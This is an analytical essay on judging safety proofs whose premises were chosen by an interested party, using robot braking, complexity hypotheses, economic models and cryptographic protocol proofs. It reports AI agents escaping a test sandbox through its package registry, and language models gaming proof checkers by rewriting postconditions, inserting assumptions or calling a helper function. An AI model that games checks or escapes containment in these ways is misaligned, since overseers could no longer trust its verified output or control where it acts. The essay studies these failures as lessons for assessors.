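# Valid proofs from chosen premises: how to judge a safety proof supplied by an interested party

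## What a valid proof establishes and what it leaves to its premises

A deductive proof is a series of steps from premises to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Engineers have begun to use such proofs for safety claims, such as the claim that the core of an operating system never lets one program read another's memory. Some researchers want the same kind of guarantee for advanced AI systems.

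The prover is the person, company or AI system that supplies a safety proof. The assessor is the person or body, perhaps a regulator or a customer, that has to decide whether to rely on it. Often the prover is an interested prover, meaning one that gains if the assessor accepts the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. The prover has usually also chosen the premises, which are everything the proof takes as given, including axioms, definitions, assumptions about how the world behaves, and limits on the situations in question. Self-interest cannot make a bad deduction good, but an interested prover may have picked favourable premises, just as it could pick favourable evidence. To find out whether it has, an assessor must first separate what the deduction settles from what it leaves open.

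### Valid arguments and sound ones

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. "All fish can fly, a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is a valid argument with a false premise and a false conclusion. "All fish can fly, a sparrow is a fish, so a sparrow can fly" is also valid, but it has two false premises and a true conclusion. So when a premise is false, an argument's validity gives no information about whether its conclusion is true. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is also true. An assessor needs a sound argument, but a correct derivation shows only that the argument is valid.

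Logicians also use "sound" in a different sense, for the programs that check proofs. A proof checker, such as Lean, compares every step of a formal proof with fixed rules. A sound checker accepts only correct derivations, and it would accept the one about the flying trout. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) separates the soundness of the checker from the soundness of the theory it implements, meaning its axioms and rules. A checker can be sound even if its theory proves falsehoods. Bugs can also make a checker accept wrong derivations when the theory is faultless, as happened with Lean in 2026.

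### A robot that stops in time

Suppose a vendor offers a proof that its delivery robot always stops before touching a person. Written out in full, the proof has twelve lines. The vendor assumes six of them:

1. The robot never moves faster than 2 m/s.
2. It begins to brake no later than 0.1 s after it detects a person.
3. Once it brakes, it loses at least 4 m/s of speed per second until it stands still.
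4. It detects every person by the time that person is 2 m away.
5. Nobody approaches the robot faster than 1.5 m/s.
6. "Stops before touching a person" means that the robot's speed reaches zero while there is still a gap between the two.

The other six follow by arithmetic and the elementary laws of motion:

7. During the reaction delay the robot travels at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m (from 1 and 2).
8. Braking takes at most 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 s and covers at most 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.5 m (from 1 and 3).
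9. The robot therefore stands still within 0.6 s of detecting the person, after at most 0.7 m (from 2, 7 and 8).
10. In 0.6 s the person covers at most 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 m (from 5 and 9).
11. Together they close the gap by at most 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 m (from 9 and 10).
12. The gap was 2 m or more at detection, so at least 0.4 m remains, and the robot has stopped before touching the person (from 4, 6 and 11).

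Anyone with a pocket calculator or a proof checker can confirm lines 7 to 12, but this does not test lines 1 to 6. The speed limit in line 5 is a claim about people, the braking figure is a claim about brakes and floors, and the sensing range has to hold even when someone steps out from behind a door. Line 6 is a definition, so it cannot be false, but an assessor may find that it leaves out something important, such as a person falling over a robot that has already stopped.

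### The proof as a conditional

Here A stands for the six premises taken together and C for the conclusion. In ordinary logic, the deduction theorem lets anyone who has derived C from A convert the derivation into one that proves the single statement "if A then C" without assuming A. The statement "if lines 1 to 6 hold, the robot always stops before touching a person" is therefore proved unconditionally. It is true of the vendor's robot on a dry floor and on an icy one. It is even true of a robot with no brakes, because such a robot fails line 3 and a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.

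A correct derivation gives the assessor only this conditional, but it is useful in two ways. Someone who establishes A by other means, such as measuring brakes and watching how people move, may conclude C. If a moving robot ever strikes a person, an accident investigator can conclude that at least one of lines 1 to 5 was false on that occasion, but can't tell from the conditional which one.

The conditional also does not imply that C is false if A is false. Suppose a child runs towards the robot at 3 m/s. In 0.6 s the child covers 1.8 m and the robot up to 0.7 m, a total of up to 2.5 m, which is more than the sensing range. The calculation therefore no longer yields the conclusion (it stops doing so at some speed above the assumed 1.5 m/s). But the robot may still stop in time. If it was moving at 1 m/s, it would stop after 0.35 s, and the gap would have closed by less than 1.3 m. The assessor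 has lost the vendor's reason for believing that the robot always stops in time.

One further premise is easy to overlook because it concerns the physical robot, whereas the calculation concerns only a numerical model of it. For the conclusion to hold for the physical robot, the robot must do nothing that the model rules out. Kang and Kim list this match between model and deployed system among four conditions that an accepted safety proof depends on but does not establish. The other three are that the proof checker is sound, that the underlying theory is consistent, and that the formal definition of safety means what people mean by the word. They place the match outside the mathematical proof, as a link between symbols and the world. That classification is reasonable, but an assessor who wants a conclusion about the physical robot still has to count the match as a premise.

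Kang and Kim illustrate this with an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was running in an isolated test environment escaped through the environment's package registry, the component from which programs fetch software. The tests of the environment had assumed that the registry could only be used to fetch packages, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but Kang and Kim observe that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

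### A false premise: 3SUM and shortest paths

Computational complexity theory, the study of how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem, is a useful example because its theorists state their premises at the start of their theorems. They do this because the field lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Theorists instead prove results of the form "if this problem is hard, so is that one". In October 2026, several of the premises in these results changed status within weeks.

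The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and according to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm can lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and the corresponding hypothesis puts the same limit at 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found the decisive algorithm and also checked the main results in Lean.

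A typical theorem that rests on the 3SUM hypothesis is that if 3SUM needs about n² steps, then so does checking whether a set of n points in the plane contains three on one line. The proof is a reduction, which means it translates one problem into another. Each number x in a list of different numbers becomes the point (x, x³). The line through the points for a and b has slope a² + ab + b², and comparing this with the slope for b and c shows that the three points lie on a line exactly when a + b + c = 0. So any fast method for finding three points on a line also gives a fast method for 3SUM.

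That conditional is as true now as it was in September, but its premise is false, so it no longer supports its conclusion. The reduction turns a fast method for points into one for numbers. It doesn't turn a fast method for numbers into one for points, so the new 3SUM algorithm doesn't help with the points. Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore list as an open question whether a faster method for points exists.

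For other problems the conclusion itself turned out false. One is tree edit distance, the least editing needed to turn one branching structure into another, which is used to compare RNA molecules. Theorists had shown by reductions in both directions that tree edit distance and all-pairs shortest paths either both have an algorithm with an exponent below 3 or both lack one. While the hypothesis stood, they inferred that tree edit distance had no such algorithm. Now that the hypothesis has been refuted, the other reduction implies that one exists. The refutation settles this case, unlike that of the points, because theorists had proved "if C then A" as well as "if A then C", and the second statement alone leaves C open when A is false.

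Some conclusions were still supported because their proofs had used only part of the premise. Van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak had conjectured lower bounds for multiplying matrices when a hint about the data arrives early. The conjectures cover a range of hint sizes, described by a parameter between 0 and 1, and the new algorithm refutes them for values below 0.1204. Their main theorems, about updating the inverse of a matrix as its entries change, need the conjectures at much higher values, around 0.53 in one case, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams found the theorems unaffected. An assessor who hears that a premise has failed should therefore ask how much of it the proof needed.

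The refutation relied on the old conditional theorems. Earlier researchers had reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks, to show that the triangle problem was hard. The new algorithm solves a version of the triangle problem quickly, and the same reductions, slightly modified, turn it into fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. As in the accident investigator's case, the theorems' conclusion was false, so their premise had to be false too.

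Two more premises were refuted at the end of October. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published a refutation, then Anthropic published its own, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. A stronger version of the hypothesis was also refuted, because it implies the ordinary one. Fortnow remarked in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that refuting the two hypotheses does not make their implications false.

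In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained that the press reported conditional theorems as if they were unconditional. One of his examples was the claim that nobody could improve on the known methods for edit distance, the number of changes that turn one string of letters into another. In a post that year, Fortnow defended the journalists for getting people interested, and he thought a disproof of such assumptions was unlikely in the near future. The edit distance theorem had the strong hypothesis as its premise. The theorem is still valid, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to believe that the known methods can't be improved.

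Refuting a premise may make little practical difference. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about one per cent of the steps, before counting the new algorithm's enormous constant factors. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT amounts to an exhaustive search on every input that fits into the memory of any computer. One way to repair the argument is to adopt a weaker premise, which yields a weaker conclusion. Gasarch suggested in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that theorists might now assume that no 3SUM algorithm gets below an exponent of 1.5. The same bound would then apply to the equivalent problems. Gasarch expected this premise to last only until an AI system refuted it.

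### A true premise: Unique Games

The Unique Games Conjecture had the opposite outcome. In a unique game, every point of a network gets a label from a fixed list, and each connection has a rule that pairs each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that satisfying many such rules at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains. More exactly, for any two small positive numbers ε and δ, with enough labels it is NP-hard to tell games in which some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no labelling satisfies more than δ. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture with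 a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, recalls that many complexity theorists had doubted the conjecture. The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, by contrast, had been widely believed.

The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. A fast algorithm from 1995 always reaches at least 0.878 of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) records that the best result without the conjecture covered only shares above 16/17, or about 0.941. The NP-hardness of guaranteeing 0.9, for example, therefore depended on the conjecture. The conjecture has now been proved, so this conclusion is a theorem too. The argument deriving it from the conjecture was already valid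 and lacked only a proof of its premise.

The same release contained direct proofs of NP-hardness for Max-Cut and a large family of related problems, according to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes. These proofs do not rely on the conjecture. If the conjecture had turned out false, the old argument would no longer have supported its conclusion, but the conclusion would still have been true.

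Before removing a premise from a theorem, one should check that the statement that has been proved is the one the theorem assumes. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) assumes a version of the conjecture for networks in which all points on the same side have the same number of connections, and for every sufficiently long list of labels. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the Lean theorem provides one fixed list of labels for each choice of ε and δ. Specialists can probably derive the assumed version from the Lean theorem without much trouble, but that step needs its own proof.

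The Max-Cut result still depends on a premise in one sense. It is now a theorem that doing better than 0.878 is NP-hard, but this rules out a fast algorithm that does better only if P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Nobody has proved that yet.

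## How an interested prover can choose premises that give the wanted result

Many theorists relied on the 3SUM hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, so nobody could quietly change either one to suit a single theorem. A robot vendor has more freedom because it writes its premises for one product and can revise them until the proof works.

### Every consistent conclusion has a proof

Suppose a vendor wants to prove a conclusion C. Unless C contradicts itself, at least one consistent set of premises entails it, because C follows from C. The vendor can therefore produce a valid proof of C whether C is true or false, so the existence of such a proof is not evidence for C.

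Logic hardly restricts the vendor's choice of premises, since even a proof whose only premise is its conclusion is valid. The assessor's judgement is the main limit, because no assessor would accept such a proof. Similarly, Ellis and Spiegler (2024) observe in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* that research communities accept a result only if it comes with an assumption that lets the data single out an answer, and that nobody can test this assumption. But many sets of premises entail the same conclusion, so the vendor can look through them and submit one that the assessor would find plausible. The deduction may be faultless even though the vendor selected its premises to reach that conclusion.

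Kang and Kim's definition of assurance guards against this. They call a statement assured when someone has a derivation of it in a formal system, and they require people to fix that system before choosing the statement. Otherwise, one could pick a system that yields the statement, and every statement would be trivially assured. They also require the system to be consistent, since any statement can be derived in an inconsistent one.

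Even when the system is fixed, a prover can choose premises by putting them in the statement to be proved. The robot vendor's conditional, which has lines 1 to 6 as its "if" part, can be proved using only arithmetic and the laws of motion, which nobody chose to suit this proof. Under Kang and Kim's definition, the conditional is assured but its conclusion alone is not. The vendor can still write lines 1 to 6 as it likes, but it has to show them.

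### Five ways to rescue a failed proof

Suppose the vendor releases a faster robot, with a top speed of 3 m/s, and leaves the other premises as they were. The robot now travels 0.3 m during the reaction delay and 1.125 m while braking, and stops after 0.85 s. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.275 m in that time. Together they close the gap by 2.7 m, but the gap at detection may be only 2 m, so the proof fails. The vendor could slow the robot down or change a premise, which it can do in at least five ways.

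The crudest method is to assume the conclusion in different words. The vendor adds the premise that the robot's controller "maintains protective distance at all times", and defines protective distance as enough room to stop before contact. The premise reads like a description of a component, but it contains the whole conclusion.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that language models did the same thing when writing proofs about programs in Verus, a tool that checks Rust code. Each function has preconditions, which the proof may assume, and postconditions, which it must establish. The models cheated most often by changing these. In one example, a model deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, so they became preconditions and the proof was trivial. Another model was working on a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are below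 a threshold. Just before the function returned "true", the model inserted a command to assume that they all were. The function was correct, but Verus would have accepted the assumption even if it hadn't been.

Kang and Kim describe a less obvious case. If a program that learns a probability from data assumes that its observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, it can derive that its estimates will converge on the true value. Kang and Kim object that this treats a claim about the data as an axiom, and they call it circular when the true probability is what the program is meant to learn.

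The vendor can also narrow the threat model, the premises about what an attacker or a hostile environment can do. It lowers the assumed walking speed from 1.5 m/s to 0.6 m/s, arguing that people slow down near a robot. The person then covers 0.51 m, the person and the robot together close less than 1.94 m, and the proof works. Many people probably do slow down, but someone reading a phone may not.

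The vendor can also idealise a component. If the sensor's data sheet gives a range of 3 m, measured in an empty hall, the vendor can assume that the robot detects everyone at 3 m. The gap then closes by 2.7 m, leaving 0.3 m. The testers of OpenAI's isolated environment made this kind of assumption when they treated the package registry as if it could only fetch packages.

A prover can also get the wanted result by restricting the operating conditions. On a clean, dry floor and with new tyres, the robot may brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². It would then stop after 0.475 s, and the gap would close by less than 1.6 m. This premise may be true of every robot on such a floor, so an assessor can hardly object that it is false. But hospitals and warehouses also have wet floors, which the proof does not cover.

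Finally, the vendor can weaken the definition of "safe". Under the original premises, the faster robot may still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when it reaches the person. If the vendor defines "safe" as never striking anyone at more than 1.5 m/s, it can prove the robot safe without changing anything else.

Each of these changes except the first could be ordinary engineering judgement. Every model leaves something out, and a sensor range of 2 m may have been too cautious. An assessor who reads only the final version can't tell whether the stated reason for a premise came before the premise or after it.

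### What searching does to the odds

Suppose the vendor can write 20 sets of premises that each entail the conclusion, and each set has a 5% chance of being false and yet looking acceptable. If the sets are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them is false but acceptable is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Suppose the faster robot does not always stop in time. Then every set of premises that entails the conclusion contains a falsehood, and the 5% is the rate at which the assessor misses it. An assessor who catches 95 out of 100 false sets is reliable against a vendor with a single set. But a vendor that can write 20 sets and predict the assessor's reaction to each has a 64% chance of finding one that passes. With five sets the chance is 23%, and with 60 it is 95%.

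A stricter assessor helps only if searching takes a lot of work. If the assessor misses one false set of premises in a thousand, a vendor who tries a thousand such sets has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. Engineers would need years to write a thousand drafts, but language models have made large searches easy. In the project that reported the cheating, models generated 43.2 million candidate programs with proofs over two rounds.

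The 64% depends heavily on the independence assumption. If all 20 sets differ only in the walking speed, an assessor who knows how fast people walk will reject most of them together, and the vendor gains little by writing more than one. If the assessor's reactions were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 5%. The vendor gains most from sets that rely on different kinds of premise, such as one on the sensor and another on the floor, because an assessor who knows about sensors may know little about floors. The 64% is the chance that the vendor can find a set the assessor will accept, not the chance that a proof the assessor has received is wrong, which also depends on how many robots stop in time.

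None of this requires bad intent. An engineer whose proof fails rereads the premises, notices that the sensor range looks cautious, and changes it to match the data sheet. The change is well justified, the proof now works, and the engineer stops there. If the proof had worked the first time, nobody would have checked the sensor range or looked for premises that were too generous. An honest researcher who adjusts assumptions until the proof works ends up with much the same selection of premises as a dishonest one. Language models can produce this selection too, because training favours whatever the checker accepts. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* found that models tended to cheat more and more unless the developers filtered the cheating proofs out of the training data.

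### Chameleon models in finance

Economists have long argued about this problem, since their models are also deductions from chosen assumptions. *Camaleones* (Pfleiderer, 2014), the Spanish translation of an English essay later published in a journal as *Chameleons* (2020), compares choosing assumptions with choosing data. Empirical researchers regard it as a grave fault to keep only the data that support a result. Theorists can do something similar by starting from the result and working backwards to the assumptions it requires, which Pfleiderer calls theoretical cherry-picking. Pfleiderer does not go as far as saying that a skilled modeller can obtain any result, but thinks the range is wide.

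Pfleiderer uses the term "bookshelf model" for a model that someone builds only to see what follows from certain assumptions. It only has to be logically correct. Before anyone applies it to banks or governments, it should pass a real-world filter, which checks whether its assumptions are reasonable given what people already know and whether it leaves out anything important. A chameleon is a model that people apply to the world without this filter. When a critic questions the assumptions, its defenders reply that it is only a theoretical exercise, then use it for policy again once the critic has gone. Pfleiderer blames the people who use the model this way, since models have no motives.

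One example is "Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks", a paper that Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz circulated in 2012. A highly leveraged bank finances itself almost entirely with borrowed money, such as deposits, and has little capital of its own to absorb losses. The paper's model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest within the bank. In its main results, the bank's assets carry no risk and each equal increase in the share of deposit funding adds the same benefit, so the bank should finance itself with deposits alone. DeAngelo and Stulz openly stated that they had left out important factors. But in 2013 an article in *The Economist* against forcing banks to hold more capital cited the result as something they had shown about banks. Pfleiderer answers with an imaginary paper by "Bacardi and Mondavi", which leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs and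 proves that people should drink whenever they are awake.

Pfleiderer also gives an example of applying the filter. In a model by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, bank managers could threaten to withhold their skills unless they receive more pay. Depositors who can withdraw at any moment would respond to such a threat with a run on the bank, so this fragile funding deters the managers from making it. Diamond and Rajan did not claim that this describes modern banking, but others have used the idea to argue against higher capital requirements. Pfleiderer points out that JP Morgan lost 6.2 billion dollars on bad trades in 2012 and its creditors did not run. They would presumably not have run if its managers had demanded the same sum in bonuses, so fear of a run can't be what stops managers from making such demands. An assessor can test the premises of a safety proof in the same way, by comparing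 them with well-known facts, without a statistical study.

Many economists would say that the filter is illegitimate. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that one should judge a model by the accuracy of its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. Pfleiderer agrees that no model is completely realistic, but replies that Friedman's rule, taken literally, leads to absurdity. Among all possible models that predict inflation, some will fit the past very well by chance. Most of these will do worse on new data, but a large number will go on fitting for years, perhaps including one in which inflation depends on the height of last year's Oscar-winning actors. Nobody would take that model seriously, whatever its record, because its assumptions conflict with everything people know about prices. So people do judge models by their assumptions, and the only question is which unrealistic assumptions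 are harmless. In a comment on the essay, Paul Krugman suggested asking of an assumption, "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" (quoted by the blogger himaginary, 2014, in *カメレオン*). By that standard, a braking figure from a dry floor is good enough for a robot that runs only on dry floors.

Hatcher and Minford (2023) argue against Pfleiderer in *Chameleon models in economics* that economists should test models rigorously wherever possible instead of rejecting them beforehand with a reality filter. They have a point, because a filter that relies on what people find reasonable may also reject assumptions that are surprising but true. But a safety proof is most useful where nobody can test the conclusion thoroughly. No trial could cover every encounter, which is why the vendor offers a proof that the robot always stops. The assessor therefore still has to examine the premises,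 some of which can be tested one at a time.

### How selected premises differ from selected evidence

If all six of the vendor's premises are true, the robot stops in time, no matter how many other sets the vendor tried and discarded. An assessor who has established every premise can therefore ignore the vendor's search for them. This differs from selective reporting of evidence, where a drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the two favourable ones can give readers a mistaken idea of the drug even if both reports are accurate.

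Few assessors can check every premise. They measure what they can and accept the rest because it seems plausible, but the vendor selected its premises to seem plausible. The proof lists the premises the vendor chose but not the others it tried, so the assessor can't tell whether the walking speed of 0.6 m/s was the vendor's first estimate or its twentieth. The vendor may not know either, because it may not have recorded the alternatives and would have looked for them only if its first attempt had failed.

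Readers can also miss a premise that is stated openly. Pfleiderer points out that a dubious assumption stands out in a simple model, but in a complicated one it is harder to notice the assumption and to work out how much of the result depends on it. A vendor can therefore hide a dubious premise more easily in a proof with six hundred premises than in one with six.

### Where the argument is weak

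A prover can't choose the premises if someone else has already fixed them. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training system in which a language model receives a specification, meaning a formal statement of what a program should do, and must write the program and its proof. The system extracts the specification from the model's submission and compares it with the original, so it catches any clause that the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. It also looks for unchecked assumptions. A model would therefore gain nothing by turning postconditions into preconditions.

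The quality of a fixed specification depends on whoever wrote it, as *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) acknowledges, and a prover can still search for programs that exploit its weaknesses. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a model that earned the full reward without writing the intended algorithm. In some tasks the file already contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model returned its result. The checker correctly accepted the program because it satisfied the specification, but the specification was too weak to define what its writers wanted. So even when the prover doesn't choose the premises, the assessor has to ask whether they are good enough and whether the person who chose them had an interest of their own.

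Selection also matters little for premises that everyone shares, because the vendor did not choose them to favour its own robots. Kang and Kim note that every proof in a given theory depends on the same premise, the theory's consistency, which people have studied for a century. They think that proofs can likewise share a checker and mathematical definitions. But the match between a model and a particular deployed system has to be examined afresh for each system. An interested prover has room to choose among local premises of this kind, such as the sensor range and the behaviour of people nearby.

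An assessor can check some local premises directly. With a measuring tape and a speed gun, they can measure the robot's speed and braking on the customer's own floor in a day, so a false figure for either is a poor choice for the vendor, however plausible it looks. The premise about walking speed is harder to check because it covers everyone who will ever come near the robot.

Some conclusions also can't be reached from any acceptable premises. Suppose the assessor insists that the proof cover a person who steps out of a doorway 0.3 m in front of the original robot while it is moving at 2 m/s. The robot travels 0.2 m during the reaction delay. To stop within the remaining 0.1 m, it would have to decelerate at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary tyres can't grip a floor that well. Every set of premises the vendor writes must therefore leave out the doorway or assume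 impossible brakes, and an assessor who knows to look for this will reject them all. The 5% in the calculation is then close to zero for every set, and writing more sets doesn't help because they all fail for the same reason.

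## Finding every premise the proof depends on

An assessor can examine only the premises they know about, and the prover's list is often incomplete. An interested prover may leave out an awkward premise on purpose, but honest provers leave premises out too, usually because they never noticed them.

The robot vendor's list has such a gap. According to line 4, the robot detects every person by the time they are 2 m away, and line 12 treats those 2 m as the distance between the person and the robot. Suppose the sensor sits 0.5 m behind the front bumper and its range is measured from the sensor. A person at the edge of the range is then only 1.5 m from the bumper, and the robot and the person may move 1.6 m closer together before the robot has stopped. The vendor's measurements and arithmetic are correct, but the robot can still hit someone. The missing premise is that the range is measured from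 the front bumper.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

To find such gaps, an assessor can start at the conclusion and ask of each line what it relies on. They follow every answer back until they reach something the prover has not derived, and write it down. The finished list should contain:

1. The stated hypotheses, which form the "if" part of the theorem, such as the robot's top speed. The assessor should copy them from the formal statement, because summaries tend to drop some.
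2. The definitions. The assessor replaces every technical term with its definition, and the terms in that definition with theirs, until only words with an agreed meaning remain. This would have raised the question of where the 2 m begin.
3. The axioms. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, including any that the prover added.
4. The assumed lemmas, which are results the prover uses without proving them. In cryptography they usually include the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve.
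5. The model of the system, including the threat model. Whatever the model leaves out also counts as a premise, because the prover is assuming that it makes no difference.
6. The claim that the deployed system matches the model. This needs a separate entry for each part of the model, with the exact product version and settings.

A patient reader can list every hypothesis, definition, axiom and lemma, because they are all in the proof or the files it uses. Omissions from the model are harder to find, because they do not appear in the text. The best way to find them is to compare the model with the product's technical standard, its source code or a working device, and note every difference.

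Even standard definitions need care. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) discusses the usual definition of a secure digital signature, which dates from 1984. Roughly, it requires that nobody can forge another person's signature on a new message. But some schemes that meet the definition still let Bob create a new key of his own that also fits a signature Alice has already made. This hardly matters for a signed letter, but in an online lottery where players sign their numbers, Bob could use such a key to claim Alice's winnings. In 2015, a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, turned out to have this weakness. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but the developers repaired the protocol before deploying it.

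### Kang and Kim's four conditions

The assessor can check the list against Kang and Kim's four conditions: a sound checker, a consistent theory, adequate definitions and an adequate link between the model and the deployed system. Kang and Kim have in mind a theorem with no hypotheses, which states that a program never does a certain bad thing on any input. If a theorem has hypotheses, the assessor has to add them to the four conditions.

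An assessor can guard against bugs like those Lean's developers fixed in 2026 by running the proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

It is enough for the theory to be consistent, because a consistent theory with basic arithmetic can't prove a false safety statement of this kind, though it can prove some other falsehoods. Suppose a theory proves that a program never crashes, but the program crashes on a certain input after 900 steps. Running the program on that input for 900 steps confirms the crash, and a theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce this finite calculation as a proof. The theory would then prove both that the program never crashes and that it does, so it would be inconsistent.

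No calculation can confirm that the definitions and the link are adequate. For a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, the link specifies which channels of the real machine count as inputs and which events count as an escape. Inside the formal system this is another definition, so no derivation can show that it is wrong, and someone has to check it by comparing the model with the machine.

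Kang and Kim consider the link special to security. Mathematicians also need a sound checker, a consistent theory and adequate definitions, but the zeta function has no deployed version that a theorem about it could fail to match. In security, an adversary tests the match on the deployed system. The robot vendor needs such a match even without an adversary, so the contrast is between mathematics and anything that people deploy. But an adversary makes a mismatch much more dangerous. If the brakes fail to match the model on one floor tile in a million, the robot will rarely need to stop on that tile. An attacker who discovers an equally rare mismatch can trigger it every time.

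### Bluetooth pairing

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by radio. In one common method, each device picks a secret whole number, a for Alice's device and b for Bob's. Both know a public point P on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added by fixed formulas. Alice sends A = aP, the sum of a copies of P, and Bob sends B = bP. Both can then compute abP, and its x-coordinate becomes the key.

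An intruder between the two devices could replace A and B with other points. To prevent this, each device combines the x-coordinates of A and B with two random numbers, scrambles the result with a hash function and displays it as a six-digit number. The owner confirms that the two displays match.

In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published what he described as a rigorous proof that this method is secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann presented an attack on it. Koblitz and Menezes report that the attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The intruder changes both y-coordinates to 0 and leaves the x-coordinates alone. The six-digit numbers depend only on the x-coordinates, so they still match.

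The altered points are not on the intended curve, but the addition formulas do not use the curve's constant term, so the devices calculate as if the points lay on a different curve. On that curve, a point with y-coordinate 0 added to itself gives the "point at infinity", which plays the role of zero. If b is even, Bob's device adds together an even number of copies of the point and gets zero, which many implementations store as (0, 0), so its key is 0. The same happens to Alice's device if a is even. a and b are each even with probability 1/2, so with probability 1/4 both devices use the key 0, which the intruder also knows.

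Lindell's proof treated the points as elements of an abstract group, which have no coordinates. In the protocol he analysed, the devices therefore hashed all of A and B. A changed y-coordinate would have changed the hash, and the two displays would have differed with probability 0.999999. An assessor who compared the formula in the proof with the one in the standard would have found that the standard hashes only the x-coordinates of A and B, and could then have asked what happens if someone changes the y-coordinates.

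Because the proof uses an abstract group, it has a second, unstated premise, that whatever a device receives is an element of the group. A real device can check this by putting the coordinates it receives into the curve's equation, and the altered points would have failed. The attack worked because the devices neither made this check nor hashed the y-coordinates.

### Twelve years of TLS proofs

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In TLS 1.0, from 1999, the sender attaches a tag to each message, computed from the message and a secret key, so the recipient can detect changes. The sender then adds padding to fill a whole number of blocks and encrypts them. Each block is mixed with the encrypted block before it, and the first with a starting value.

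In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that attaching a tag and then encrypting in this way is secure, and he assured users in his paper's abstract that current implementations were safe. He left the padding out of his model and assumed that every packet had a new random starting value. Koblitz and Menezes describe how attackers later exploited both simplifications.

In 2003 Canvel and three colleagues described an attack that uses the padding. The attacker alters an encrypted message and sends it to the recipient, who rejects it at once if the padding is wrong but takes longer if only the tag is wrong. The attacker can work out part of the original text by timing the rejections of many altered messages. In 2011 Duong and Rizzo's BEAST attack used the starting values. Real TLS 1.0 took the last encrypted block, which an eavesdropper could see, as the next starting value instead of choosing one at random.

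TLS 1.1, from 2006, made the recipient keep processing a message after finding wrong padding and reject it only when checking the tag. The designers thought the remaining timing difference was too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved this version secure in a model where a rejection does not reveal its cause. They warned that their proof might not apply if a rejection did reveal its cause. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson presented an attack on TLS 1.1 that used timing to learn the cause of a rejection.

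All these provers were honest. Krawczyk and Lindell simplified their models as cryptographers routinely do, and Paterson helped write both the 2011 proof and the attack that showed its limits. Each TLS proof was correct for its model, but each model left out what the next attack used. The provers left out these details because they were hard to model, not because including them would have harmed their interests. An interested prover could leave out the same details and give the same reason, and an assessor would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

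The provers did differ in what they told their readers. In his abstract, Krawczyk applied a result about a model to real implementations. Paterson and his colleagues stated the condition their proof needed, so defenders knew what to test. Attackers could have used it too, because a proof gives them less reason to try the attacks it rules out and more reason to test its premises.

Timing also undermined a proof about seL4, a small operating-system core. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes how Murray and colleagues proved in 2013 that seL4 keeps programs from reading information they should not have. Their proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, the Spectre attack exposed secrets through small differences in how long a processor took to run certain code. The proof had not covered these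 timing differences.

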